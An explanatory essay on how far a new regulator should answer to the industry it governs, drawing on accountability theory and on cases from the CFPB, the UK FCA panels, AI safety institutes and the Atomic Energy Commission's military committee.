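# Should a new regulator answer to the industry it oversees?

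## What it means to hold a regulator to account

A regulator is a public body that makes or applies rules for an activity such as banking, electricity supply or the sale of medicines. Regulators that work at a distance from elected politicians once existed mainly in a few sectors, such as financial markets, or a few countries, such as the United States. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes how, since the 1990s, governments have set them up in many more fields and nearly everywhere. As a result, unelected officials now make many of the decisions about what a household pays for power or which drugs a pharmacy may sell.

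The staff of a regulator for a new technology must write rules for the companies that own it, the people who run it, and the engineers and scientists who build it, all of whom know the technology better than the staff do. These people, together called the governed community, may well ask for a formal say over the regulator, such as seats on a committee it has to consult or a power to delay rules they think mistaken. Any formal power of theirs to question, delay, redirect or stop the regulator is a check. A defender of a check can call it a way of holding the regulator to account, while an opponent can call it a way for the industry to escape its regulator. Judging between them requires a fairly exact idea of what accountability is.

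### Accountability as a relationship

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the concept of accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposed a narrower meaning. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, here the regulator, and a forum that receives its account, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If any of these parts is missing, the relationship is not accountability. A regulator that only publishes a yearly report is transparent but not accountable, because no particular body has a right to question it about the report.

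Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. Bovens holds that consequences must also be possible, even if nobody ever imposes them, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress. A consequence can be a fine, a resignation, bad publicity or the forum's use of a veto to block or amend a decision. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. By the same reasoning, a panel of engineers with no powers of its own could hold a regulator to account if ministers regularly acted on its findings.

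Who answers to whom has changed over the centuries. In 1085 William I required the landholders of England to give royal agents a count of their possessions, so subjects answered to the sovereign. In modern usage, accountability means that public authorities answer to citizens. A regulator holds firms to account while answering to other bodies itself. An industry check is unusual because the firms that answer to the regulator also hold it to account, which gives each side power over the other.

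A regulator that consults firms on a draft rule is gathering advice before it acts, whereas accountability concerns what it has already done. Bovens therefore treats consultation as a form of participation rather than accountability, in which firms contribute views but cannot judge the regulator's conduct or attach consequences to it. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), which draws on a survey of 48 regulators in 26 countries, warns that people confuse consultation with consensus and then expect the final decision to contain what they asked for.

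Responsiveness is a disposition to heed the needs and preferences of the people a decision affects. It is close to what Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, called accountability as a virtue, a quality for which one praises an official. He distinguished this from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold that official to account. A regulator could be extremely responsive to an industry without owing anyone an explanation, and so without being accountable in this second sense.

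Control means having power over someone, including through orders, budgets and laws that direct conduct in advance. Accountability is the kind of control that works through explanation and judgement. A committee that could stop a rule without hearing the regulator's reasons would control the regulator without holding it to account. If the committee first had to question the regulator and judge its answers, it would do both. In practice the two are hard to separate, as Bovens admits, because officials anticipate the verdict and adjust their policies beforehand.

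### Who may ask the questions

In most democracies, a regulator answers to several forums. Voters delegate power to legislators, legislators to ministers, and ministers to agencies, and each must account to the one that delegated to it. Courts judge whether the regulator has kept to the law. Auditors and ombudsmen examine its spending and fairness, and the public can hold it to account through elections, the press and sometimes a citizens' panel. Each forum applies its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, so another forum adds to the regulator's burden even when it asks good questions.

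Scholars do not agree on whether the regulated industry is a forum, meaning a body to which a regulator is accountable. Bovens classes accountability to interest groups and clients as "social accountability". He doubts that many of these groups are full forums, since they often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences, and some are not clearly bounded bodies to which an agency could report. Biela (2016), in *The Accountability Regimes of Independent Agencies*, examined the telecommunications and financial regulators of Switzerland and Germany under six headings: board, government, parliament, courts and auditors, expert and administrative bodies, and transnational bodies. Industry has no heading of its own, though its representatives can sit on a board. Other scholars do treat industry as a body to which a regulator might report. The OECD lists reporting to the executive, the legislature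 "or representatives from regulated industry" among the features that academics most often use to measure a regulator's independence.

The stronger objection to treating the industry as a forum is that a firm has a stake in most of what its regulator does, while a court has no stake in the outcome and has a body of law to judge by. A weaker objection is that firms have delegated nothing to the regulator, which does not act on their behalf. That reasoning would also exclude courts, which have delegated nothing to the regulator but are forums by any account.

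The case for making a regulator answer to industry depends on what accountability is for. Bovens finds three purposes in the literature (popular control of government, prevention of abuse of power, and learning) and notes that an arrangement can serve one of them and damage another. Judicial review, for example, may restrain abuse but limit what an elected legislature can do. Answering to industry would do little for popular control, because firms do not represent voters. It could more plausibly guard against abuse, since an overbearing regulator hurts the firms it oversees first. It could also plausibly help the regulator learn, so long as the firms report honestly on how the rules work.

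### Independence from politicians and from industry

A regulator is independent of a group if it can make decisions without that group's direction. Most research deals with independence from politicians. A minister facing an election may want low electricity prices now, even if that leaves less money for maintenance later, so legislatures often limit the government's control over the regulator. The political economist Christel Koop, in *Independence and the boundaries between regulators and regulatees*, instead examines independence from the regulated firms. This helps protect against regulatory capture, in which an industry repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

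However, regulators cannot distance themselves completely from the firms they oversee. Many are funded by fees from those firms. Regulators also need information about costs, products and methods that they cannot produce entirely by themselves. And they need firms to see them as having some legitimacy, because a rule works only if people change their behaviour, and firms comply more quickly with an authority they accept. Koop concludes that the boundaries are "neither absolute nor fixed". She cites research in which financial regulators relied less on industry involvement after the 2008 crisis, and other work suggesting that understaffed agencies rely more on the sector for expertise.

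A measure that strengthens a regulator's independence from politicians can weaken its independence from industry. Gilardi built an index of formal independence from politicians by scoring the legal rules on how long an agency's head serves, who appoints and dismisses the head, who can overturn the agency's decisions, and whether its money comes from the government or from other sources, such as fees on firms. Fees make a regulator less dependent on the government, but Koop lists them among its ties to industry. The OECD considers the source of the money less important than how the amount is set and spent, and notes that a badly set fee can leave a regulator short of funds or open to capture.

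The law is also a poor guide to practice. For 16 European regulators, Maggetti compared formal independence from politicians with actual independence, judged by factors such as how often people moved between politics and the agency and how far politicians influenced its budget. Each additional point on the formal scale went with 0.37 of a point on the actual one, with a standard error of 0.43, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Formal independence accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in actual independence. Germany's financial regulator seemed more independent in practice than on paper, and the Dutch telecommunications agency less. Sixteen cases are too few to show that statutes make no difference, but they do show that a legislature can write independence into law and not get it. Maggetti also concluded that formal guarantees are neither necessary nor sufficient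 for independence from industry. In *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, OECD staff say that a regulator inside a ministry can even be more independent than one in a separate body.

Gilardi and Maggetti also suggest that an agency cannot serve both politicians and industry, so one with little independence from politicians would be largely independent of industry. This seems too simple, because firms also take their complaints to ministers and members of parliament, as the OECD observes. A minister they persuade will press the regulator for what they want.

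A regulator can be both independent and accountable. Biela found no trade-off between independence and formal accountability in the four regulators he studied, although trust, reputation and informal dealings could change how the formal arrangements worked.

### What is different about a new regulator

Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, and a new regulator has almost none. A forum can question its plans but has no record of decisions to judge. The checks that the community it will govern seeks when the regulator is set up therefore tend to be powers over future decisions, which are closer to control than to accountability.

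A new regulator's powers are also untested. A statute may allow it to inspect premises or suspend a licence, but until it uses a power and someone challenges it in court, neither the regulator nor the industry knows exactly how far that power extends. The OECD warns that unclear roles allow undue interference from government, and a firm that dislikes a decision can exploit the same uncertainty.

A new regulator needs specialists at once and has had no time to train its own, as an established agency can, so it borrows them from the industry, which employs many of them. The OECD thinks some movement back and forth can benefit both sides, especially among junior staff. Most of the regulators in its survey bar board members and agency heads from certain jobs for a time after they leave, usually two or three years. The OECD notes that this can deter the experienced industry people a regulator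 would like to hire.

The procedures are also still being written. Those who take part in the first rounds help decide who gets a hearing, on what timetable and with what kind of evidence, and those who join later inherit these rules.

The limited evidence suggests that age and contact with other regulators help an agency stay independent. Gilardi and Maggetti report that older agencies tend to be more independent of politicians in practice, and that the agencies most independent of industry are those heavily involved in European networks of regulators, where colleagues supply expertise and allies. A new regulator lacks the advantage of age, and if it oversees a new technology, it may have few colleagues abroad. It is therefore more exposed to influence than it will be later, while it also has the most to learn from the people it regulates.

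### Owners, operators and technical experts

The industry a regulator oversees includes groups with different views. At a nuclear power station, the utility and its shareholders, who own the plant, know what a rule costs and will pay for it. Control-room staff know which procedures people actually follow on a night shift, and they bear much of the danger, and often the blame, when something goes wrong. The physicists and engineers who design the plant can best judge whether a proposed test would detect the fault it targets. A seat reserved for "the industry" may go to any of these groups, and if a trade association fills it, the owners' view is likely to dominate.

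The technical experts also have standing that owners lack. Bovens treats professional accountability as a separate category, in which engineers, doctors and other trained professionals answer to peers under codes that professional bodies enforce. An engineer can therefore judge a regulator's technical work by a standard other than a company's profit. That standing has limits, because many experts work for the owners, and a new technology may not yet have a profession with a code and a disciplinary tribunal. Experts and owners also overlap, as when an engineer founds the company.

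### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, sometimes before release, and contributes to standards, the written specifications of good practice that developers may follow. Britain founded one in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025; it describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither fits the OECD's definition of a regulator, a body that statute authorises to impose obligations through legal tools such as licensing, inspection and enforcement. techUK (2024), the trade association of the British technology industry,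 stressed that the British institute "is not a regulator" and that developers still decide whether to release a system. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks that include voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards and evaluations, but no power to compel anyone. The comparison with a regulator is still partly right, because the British institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, promised "publicly accountable evaluations" and a body of evidence for policy and regulation, and because a voluntary standard becomes binding once a law or a contract adopts it. Independence from both industry and government is also at issue. The British institute's early technical staff included senior alumni of the developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the United States, two former officials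 told the Associated Press, in a report carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the centre might now soften its findings in deference to the industry, while others thought the move could bring it more prominence and money. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* calls for new statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach in Britain, which would bring the testing of AI models much closer to regulation in the OECD's sense.

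## The forms a check can take, from comment to veto

A developer can decline an AI safety institute's request, but firms under a full regulator have to comply. Their influence depends on the formal powers the law gives them, which range from a right to submit comments that the regulator has to consider to a right to veto a rule.

Suppose a new regulator oversees large battery plants, which store electricity for the grid and occasionally catch fire. It drafts a rule that would make every operator fully discharge and inspect its batteries every 90 days. The plants' owners object to the lost income. Some of their engineers object for another reason: they think repeated full discharge wears out the cells and might even make a fire more likely. What happens to the draft depends partly on which of these checks the industry holds:

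| Check | Who can use it | What it can stop | For how long | Who decides last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Anyone with an interest | Nothing | The comment period | The regulator |
| Advisory panel | The panel's members | Nothing | Until the panel reports | The regulator |
| Duty to reply in writing | A panel whose advice the regulator rejects | Nothing, unless the reply is a condition of the rule | Until the reply arrives | The regulator |
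| Court challenge | Someone the rule harms | An unlawful rule | During the case, or for good | A judge |
| Referral upwards | Whoever the statute names | Any rule within the statute's terms | Until the higher authority decides | A minister, president or legislature |
| Board seats | Industry members of the board | A rule that lacks a majority without them | Until another vote | The board's majority |
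| Consent or veto | Whoever holds it | Any rule it covers | Until the holder agrees | The holder |
| Control of funding | Whoever grants the money | The work behind a rule | Until the money returns | The funder |
| Withdrawal from a voluntary scheme | Any participant | The rule's application to that participant | As long as it stays out | The participant |

The order is approximate. For example, a judge can annul a whole rule, while two industry members on a large board may never win a vote.

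### The right to comment

American federal agencies have followed one version of this procedure since 1946. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) requires an agency to publish notice of a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must give the legal authority for the rule and either its terms or the subjects it covers. Any interested person can then submit written data, views or arguments, so a fire brigade or a neighbour has the same right to comment as a plant's owner. The agency must consider the relevant material and include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. It must then normally wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

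An engineer could use this procedure to send the battery regulator test results on worn cells. The regulator might drop the discharge and keep the inspection, or it might keep both and explain its reasons in general terms. The section sets no minimum period for comments and in most cases lets the agency decide whether to hold oral hearings. It also has large exceptions. An agency can skip the notice for policy statements and for rules that only interpret existing law, or when it finds good cause to consider the procedure impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Anyone with an interest can petition at any time to change a rule, so the engineer could try again with another year's data. Federal agencies still make most of their binding rules under the section in 2026.

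### Panels and written replies

Through open comment, the regulator hears from whoever chooses to write in. An advisory panel is a standing group that can question the regulator repeatedly and may see a proposal before the regulator has publicly committed to it.

Britain once gave such panels a right to an answer. Under section 11 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the financial regulator of the time had to consider representations from a Practitioner Panel, which spoke for firms, and a Consumer Panel, and to give written reasons to either panel whenever it disagreed with it. If a panel with the same right had proposed thermal cameras in place of a full discharge, the battery regulator would have had to explain why cameras were not good enough, but it could still have adopted the discharge rule.

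Parliament replaced this part of the Act in 2013. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) now oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. Each must still consider what its panels tell it, but need only publish responses "from time to time", in whatever manner it thinks fit. That wording, still in the Act's part on *The Regulators* in March 2026, sets no deadline and does not require an answer to each disagreement. In practice the FCA publishes a joint reply to the panels' annual reports. Its reply for 2023/24 covered what it called the "key representations", so a panel that objected to one rule might wait months for an answer, or find that the FCA did not regard the point as key.

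Amendments made in 2023 opened the process to more scrutiny without restoring the old right. Better Regulation's *Public consultation requirements* (2023) gives the text of one, which requires FCA consultations to describe any discussions with the panels on their subject. Another, in Better Regulation's *Statement of policy on panel appointments* (2023), requires the FCA to publish how it chooses panel members, which matters because a regulator that picks its own critics can pick mild ones. The Treasury has a stronger check, since the text at Better Regulation requires the FCA to tell it within 12 months what the FCA is doing about each of the Treasury's formal recommendations, or give written reasons for not acting. The FCA has no such duty to its panels.

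### Small-business panels at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Industry has had a check on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the United States, from the beginning. The 2010 law that created the CFPB also required it to convene small-business review panels, as two other agencies, for environmental protection and workplace safety, already had to. Section 609 of title 5 of the U.S. Code requires a panel when a proposed rule is likely to have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities.

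The bureau first notifies the Chief Counsel for Advocacy at the Small Business Administration, who has 15 days to identify people who can represent the affected firms. These representatives advise a panel made up entirely of federal employees from the bureau, the counsel's office and the White House budget office. The panel has 60 days to report on what it heard, and the report becomes part of the public record. The bureau then modifies its proposal "where appropriate". The counsel can waive the panel in writing, for example when the rule is urgent. According to a CFPB document for small firms, there are usually 15 to 20 representatives, who generally take part at their own expense.

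A panel of this kind would suit a company with a single battery plant. The company could explain, before the regulator published a draft, that it has no second site to supply its customers during an inspection.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2016), Congress's auditor, the GAO, examined how the four panels that had led to final rules by April 2016 had worked, and interviewed 57 of their 69 small-firm representatives. Of these, 36 thought the bureau had at least partly considered their comments, and 7 were satisfied with the final rules. Satisfaction is a poor test of a panel, since a lender facing higher costs may dislike even a good rule, and bureau officials pointed out that the rules carried out requirements in the statute. GAO's reading of selected rules is more useful because it shows that the firms could react to the agenda but had little say in setting it. The discussion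 centred on options that the bureau had put forward, and only some of the representatives' own alternatives reached the published analysis.

CFPB's *Small Business Review Panels* listed eleven panels as of July 2026, the first from February 2012 and the latest from September 2023. A discussion draft of a bill in Congress would add further steps to protect small firms. Americans for Financial Reform (2026), a campaign coalition that opposes the bill, argues that existing law already protects small firms and that the new steps would mostly help small lenders rather than the small businesses that borrow from them. The coalition is not neutral, but its distinction between lenders and borrowers is fair, because both groups can claim to speak for small business.

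### Giving reasons and giving up the decision

The battery regulator can still adopt its rule unchanged after comments, panels and written replies. These checks can make it explain itself, and the industry's influence then depends on whether the regulator finds the objections persuasive or embarrassing to ignore. Operators with a veto could block the rule without persuading anyone that full discharge damages the cells.

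A veto differs in kind from a right to comment. A legislature could give panels longer deadlines, more data and a reply to every paragraph, and the regulator would still decide. A veto, even one limited to a single type of rule, gives that decision to the people the rule is supposed to restrain.

If the engineers are right and the regulator is stubborn, a duty to give reasons may leave a harmful rule in force. A veto leaves the batteries uninspected if the engineers are wrong, or if the owners are using their argument to save money. Under a duty to give reasons, other engineers can at least test the evidence about the cells, whereas the holder of a veto need not produce any.

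A duty to give reasons can nevertheless help stop rules, because each required analysis takes time and gives a dissatisfied firm something to challenge in court. Americans for Financial Reform objects for both reasons to the analyses that the draft bill would require of the CFPB.

### Courts and politicians

When operators challenge a rule in court, the decision passes from the regulator to a judge rather than to the industry. The judge decides whether the regulator had the power to make the rule and followed the proper procedure, but does not choose between inspections every 90 days and every 180. The judge may suspend the rule during the case and annul it at the end, after which the regulator can usually try again.

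A court's suspension of a rule can matter more than its final judgment. In October 2020 the CFPB convened a small-business panel on a rule requiring lenders to report demographic data about their small-business customers, and it issued the final rule in 2023. A Texas bank and two banking trade associations immediately sued, and their case led to a stay of the compliance dates, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), a campaign group that supported the rule. Congress also passed a resolution to nullify the rule, but the president vetoed it (Law360, *Where Things Stand At The CFPB As Funding Dries Up*, 2025). In November 2025 the bureau, by then under leaders appointed by President Trump, proposed revisions. The final version, which GAO (2026) reported on in May 2026, changes which lenders and loans the rule covers and what data lenders must collect. It excludes merchant cash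 advances, in which a business receives money now in exchange for part of its future sales.

No industry opponent of the rule held a veto, but the stay and then the bureau's own postponements delayed compliance until new leaders could rewrite the rule. A temporary check can therefore have a lasting effect if a change of government is near.

The attempt in Congress is an example of referral to a higher political authority. In other arrangements, a statute lets a named body take a dispute to a minister or a president, as the Military Liaison Committee could in its disputes with the US Atomic Energy Commission. A politician does not need to find a legal error to intervene. The minister responsible for energy could suspend the battery rule because winter is coming and the grid needs every plant, or choose an interval neither side had proposed. If the law lets the rule take effect after a fixed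 period when the minister does nothing, objectors need a decision in their favour, but if the rule stays suspended until the minister decides, they can win through delay alone.

### A veto held by other regulators

The 2010 law also allowed other regulators to overturn the CFPB's rules through the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, which consists mainly of the heads of the federal financial regulators, including the CFPB's own director. The council can set aside all or part of a final CFPB rule if the rule would put at risk the safety and soundness of the banking system or the stability of the financial system, but not solely because it imposes high costs on banks (12 U.S.C. § 5513).

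Only an agency with a member on the council can petition it to set a rule aside. The agency must first have tried in good faith to resolve its concerns with the bureau, and it must file within 10 days of the rule's publication. The council can suspend the rule for up to 90 days from the filing. One clause seems to let the chair order the suspension alone, while another requires a two-thirds vote. Setting the rule aside requires two-thirds of the members then serving. If the council doesn't act within 45 days of the petition, or before the suspension ends if there is one, the petition fails and the rule stands. If the council sets the rule aside, it must publish its reasons, which a court can review.

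These conditions are hard to meet. PolicyRisk's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Established*, a summary of the law updated in September 2026, lists ten voting members on the council. A veto therefore needs seven votes when every seat is filled. If the CFPB's director supports the bureau's rule, seven of the other nine members must oppose it.

The power came close to a test in July 2017, after the CFPB issued a rule against contracts that force customers to settle disputes only by arbitration. Keith Noreika, the acting Comptroller of the Currency, whose office supervises national banks, raised safety concerns and asked for the bureau's data. His letter opened the way to using what Insurance Journal (2017) called an "untested legal provision". Richard Cordray, the CFPB's director, replied that nobody from Noreika's office had suggested in two years of work on the rule that it could threaten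 the banking system, so the office had not met the conditions for a petition (CU Times, *CFPB's Cordray Says OCC Has No Right to Challenge*, 2017). Noreika decided not to file one, according to a law firm's note, *OCC Head Does Not Challenge CFPB Arbitration Rule*. The episode produced a request for evidence and a dispute about procedure, and a duty to give reasons could have produced both without a veto. The provision was still in the Code's 2025 edition.

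Under an equivalent arrangement, the electricity network's regulator could oppose the battery rule on the grounds that simultaneous discharges would endanger the power supply. Battery operators could lobby the regulator to do so, but they could not file a petition themselves, and their lost income would not count as a reason to oppose the rule.

### Industry seats and industry consent

Seats on the governing board give the industry votes on the decision itself. The power of those votes depends on how the other members divide. Suppose two of the battery regulator's nine board members come from the industry and both oppose the rule. If the other seven favour it by five to two, it passes by five votes to four. If they favour it by four to three, it fails by five votes to four, and the two industry members have decided the outcome. Industry members will also be able to argue against proposals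 before anyone outside knows of them. The OECD notes that board members can come under considerable pressure from both government and industry, and recommends that protection against it begin with their nomination.

Requiring industry consent goes further. The battery rule cannot take effect until the operators agree, so they can block it by saying nothing. Under a veto, they must object to stop it. In both cases they can demand something unrelated to batteries in return for their agreement, such as a lower licence fee. A legislature can weaken these powers by setting a time limit or letting a minister override them. A veto that lapses after 60 days only delays the rule, and an override gives the minister the final decision.

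### Money and the power to leave

Whoever controls a regulator's funding can stop its work without opposing any particular rule. The battery rule would remain in force, but nobody would inspect the plants. If the operators funded the regulator through a levy they could refuse to renew, they would have this power.

The main threat to the CFPB's funding has come from government. The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", up to a legal limit, rather than from annual votes in Congress. Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026) explains that Justice Department lawyers concluded in November 2025 that "earnings" meant profits, at a time when the Federal Reserve was running a loss. The acting director, Russell Vought, argued that he could not lawfully ask for money. On 30 December a federal court ordered the bureau to keep asking. Kaplinsky's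 *CFPB Does An About-face On Its Funding From Fed* (2026) reported in January that Vought had requested $145 million for the first three months of the year. On 25 September 2026 a court in Oregon became the third to reject the lawyers' reading, and the first to hold that refusing to request funds also violated the Constitution.

*Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) reported in June that an appeals court had blocked the dismissal of nearly two-thirds of the bureau's staff. The dispute has since reached Congress, where the discussion draft would make the bureau depend on annual appropriations. Americans for Financial Reform predicts that the change would give the financial industry endless opportunities to lobby over the budget. A supporter could answer that elected legislators should decide what a public body spends, which is an argument for popular control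 rather than industry control.

In a voluntary scheme, each firm can leave, as AI developers can when they decline to give an institute access to a model. If the battery rule were only a code of practice and one operator withdrew, the code would still apply to the others, but nobody could inspect that operator's plants under it, and the body that wrote the code would lose that operator's data. The largest operator might not have to withdraw to change the code. If officials expected it to withdraw, they could drop the discharge requirement before publishing a draft, and an independent engineer would have no recorded objection to examine.

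## The US Atomic Energy Commission and its military committee

The US Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, took over the country's nuclear laboratories, factories and bombs from the Army on 1 January 1947. The armed forces, which had run the programme during the war and would have to use its weapons in any future war, already had a check on the commission. A committee of their representatives could appeal a dispute with it as far as the President. The scientists who had designed the weapons also had a committee, but it could only advise. Because both committees dealt with the same commission under the same statute, comparing their histories gives some idea of what a right of appeal adds to a right to advise.

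### From the May-Johnson bill to the Vandenberg amendment

War Department lawyers drafted the first bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on 3 October 1945. Nine part-time commissioners would have supervised an administrator and a deputy with wide powers, either of whom could be a serving military officer. Anyone who broke the secrecy rules would have faced up to ten years in prison. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, testified for the bill with Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's chief scientific advisers. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they argued that the commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy.

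Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable despite misgivings, but many scientists at the project's laboratories in Chicago and Oak Ridge opposed it. TIME reported that the critics disliked its emphasis on secrecy, which they thought reflected an Army view of the atom as mainly a weapon. They also feared that a full-time military administrator would dominate the part-time commissioners. The same could happen at any regulator where a part-time board oversees staff drawn from the community the agency regulates.

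The scientists had no formal power over the bill, but they had enormous prestige. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes a description of them as "men of limitless capacity". They testified, wrote to the press and lobbied Congress, and President Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November, according to the American Physical Society. They also had their own interest in the outcome, since the secrecy rules would have restricted what they could publish and discuss.

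On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that provided for five full-time commissioners, excluded serving military officers from the commission, and favoured the spread of scientific information. Groves objected that the bill's security provisions were weak, that it gave the military too small a role, and that it put the weapons in civilian custody. According to Atomic Archive, he also thought that more eminent people would serve if the work were part-time.

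In February 1946 the public learned that Canada had arrested suspected Soviet spies, and senators began to tighten the McMahon bill. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator, proposed adding a military board that the commission would have to consult. His first version covered every matter that the board itself considered relevant to the common defence and security. The Act eventually passed made defence and security its paramount objective, so a board with that remit could have claimed an interest in almost anything the commission did, including research and civilian power. After widespread protest from scientists and the public, Vandenberg accepted a narrower version in April that covered only "military applications" of atomic energy.

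The House then passed a version that put a military representative on the commission. Senators led by Vandenberg rejected this, and the House gave way, TIME reported. Congress had considered letting officers run the programme and giving one a seat on the commission, but settled on giving the military a right to be consulted and to appeal. The Act also required the director of the commission's Division of Military Application to be a member of the armed forces.

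### A right of appeal and a right to advise

Section 2(c) of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up a Military Liaison Committee of representatives from the War and Navy Departments. The secretaries of the two departments chose the members and decided how many there would be, so the commission had no say over who would criticise it.

The committee also decided which subjects it could raise. The commission had to "advise and consult" with it on all matters that the committee "deems to relate to military applications". The section listed some of these matters, including the development, manufacture, use and storage of bombs, the allocation of nuclear material for military research, and the control of information about weapons. If the commission thought a question about a reactor was purely civilian and the committee disagreed, the committee's view prevailed.

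The commission had to keep the committee "fully informed" on every such matter, which meant revealing its plans without waiting for the right question. The committee, in turn, had to keep the commission fully informed about the atomic activities of the War and Navy Departments. Each side could therefore demand facts from the other. An industry panel usually can't offer such disclosure, and a regulator usually can't require it.

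The committee could then send the commission written recommendations, but the section did not require the commission to accept them or even reply. If the committee concluded that the commission's action, proposed action or failure to act would harm the departments' ability to carry out their responsibilities under the Constitution, laws or treaties, it could refer the matter to the two secretaries. Inconvenience alone was not grounds for referral. If either secretary agreed with the committee, he could take the matter to the President, whose decision was final.

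The military committee was an advisory panel that could refer its objections upwards, which gave it more power than a right to comment but less than a veto. The section did not suspend the commission's decision during an appeal, so the committee could not get its way through delay alone. The committee also had to persuade a secretary before an objection reached the President, and a secretary who forwarded weak complaints would lose credibility. Its right to complain was unusually broad because it covered failures to act, so the commission could not avoid an appeal by doing nothing.

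Section 2(b) gave the General Advisory Committee far fewer rights than the military committee. The President appointed its nine civilian members for six-year terms, and it had to meet at least four times a year to advise on scientific and technical matters relating to materials, production, and research and development. It had no statutory right to be fully informed, to receive a reply or to appeal. Scientists did not choose the members either, although the President's appointees included some of the most respected physicists in the country, with Oppenheimer as chairman.

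These advisers had interests of their own. Two members of the committee, Isidor Rabi and Lee DuBridge, also sat on the board of the universities' corporation that ran Brookhaven, a national laboratory the commission funded. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Research*, a chapter of the commission's official history, also describes how physical scientists dominated the committee so completely that the commission set up a separate advisory committee for biology and medicine. A panel of experts can give sound advice in its own field and still leave another short of attention and money.

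### Who should hold the bombs

The most serious early dispute concerned custody of the weapons. The commission stored them and would hand them over when the President ordered it, but the armed forces wanted to hold them from the start. On 12 November 1947 the Military Liaison Committee sent a letter recommending that the commission transfer the stockpile as soon as practicable. Hewlett and Duncan (1972) record in *Atomic Shield* that the commission had still not answered twelve weeks later.

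Hewlett and Duncan's book is the commission's official history for 1947 to 1952, and it calls for some caution. The President and the Bomb, a reference site on presidential control of nuclear weapons, advises treating Richard Hewlett's histories, which begin with *The New World* (Hewlett and Anderson, 1962), as a "first draft", because commission officials could alter them. Hewlett and Duncan maintain that the commission asked for no changes except to protect classified information. Their account of the custody dispute is detailed and not especially flattering to the commission, which makes it more credible.

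Supporters of transfer argued that the armed forces should have every weapon ready for instant use, and that divided responsibility would cause confusion in an emergency. The commission's staff replied in February 1948 that an immediate transfer would raise technical difficulties, and proposed reconsidering the question in early 1949. The General Advisory Committee supported the staff. By then, however, the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, had come to see custody as a test of civilian control over atomic energy, an issue that technical improvements could not settle.

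In March, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force asked James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, to take the matter to the President. Congress had written section 2(c) before Forrestal's office existed, so the appeal went through one more person than the statute required. One of the secretaries, Kenneth Royall, had helped draft the May-Johnson bill as a War Department lawyer.

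Forrestal had meanwhile reorganised the liaison committee under a civilian chairman, Donald Carpenter, a vice-president of the Remington Arms Company. Carpenter hoped that the commission and the armed forces would make a joint recommendation. In May he took his committee and most of the commissioners to New Mexico, where they could inspect the weapons and hear both sides.

Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said that tests in the Pacific that spring had made nearly every component of the existing bombs obsolete. If the armed forces held the stockpile, the laboratory could not simply send them new parts, because many bombs would have to come back whole for modification. Inspecting stored weapons also helped his scientists find ways to improve them. General Kenneth Nichols, who commanded the military's special weapons project, answered that a weapon in a war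 plan had to be under a single military command, and that it became reliable only when the people who would use it had taken it apart, repaired it and reassembled it.

Carpenter suggested a compromise in which the armed forces would hold the bombs and give the laboratory's scientists access to them. The General Advisory Committee, meeting in June, proposed another, which was to transfer part of the stockpile. Oppenheimer had ruled that the committee could assess the technical difficulties but could not take a formal position on custody. Most members apparently thought that the armed forces could eventually learn to inspect and maintain the weapons, although they generally preferred to leave them with the commission. Their answer was less convenient for the commission than it had wanted, and neither side accepted it.

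The two sides met on 18 June, but the commissioners had already decided against a joint recommendation. In further talks with Forrestal, Lilienthal explained that a presidential order could reach the storage base in New Mexico within 30 minutes. He got the impression that Forrestal had never heard the arguments against transfer, and Royall seemed not to know about the emergency procedures. So even before the President heard the appeal, it had helped by making senior people on the military side listen to reasons that their subordinates had not passed on.

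Truman heard both sides on 21 July. Carpenter read a long memorandum from Forrestal, and Lilienthal then spoke informally about civilian control. Two days later Truman told Forrestal that he had decided against transferring custody, though he might reconsider after the autumn elections. In his public statement, he described custody as one of the "proper functions of the civil authorities".

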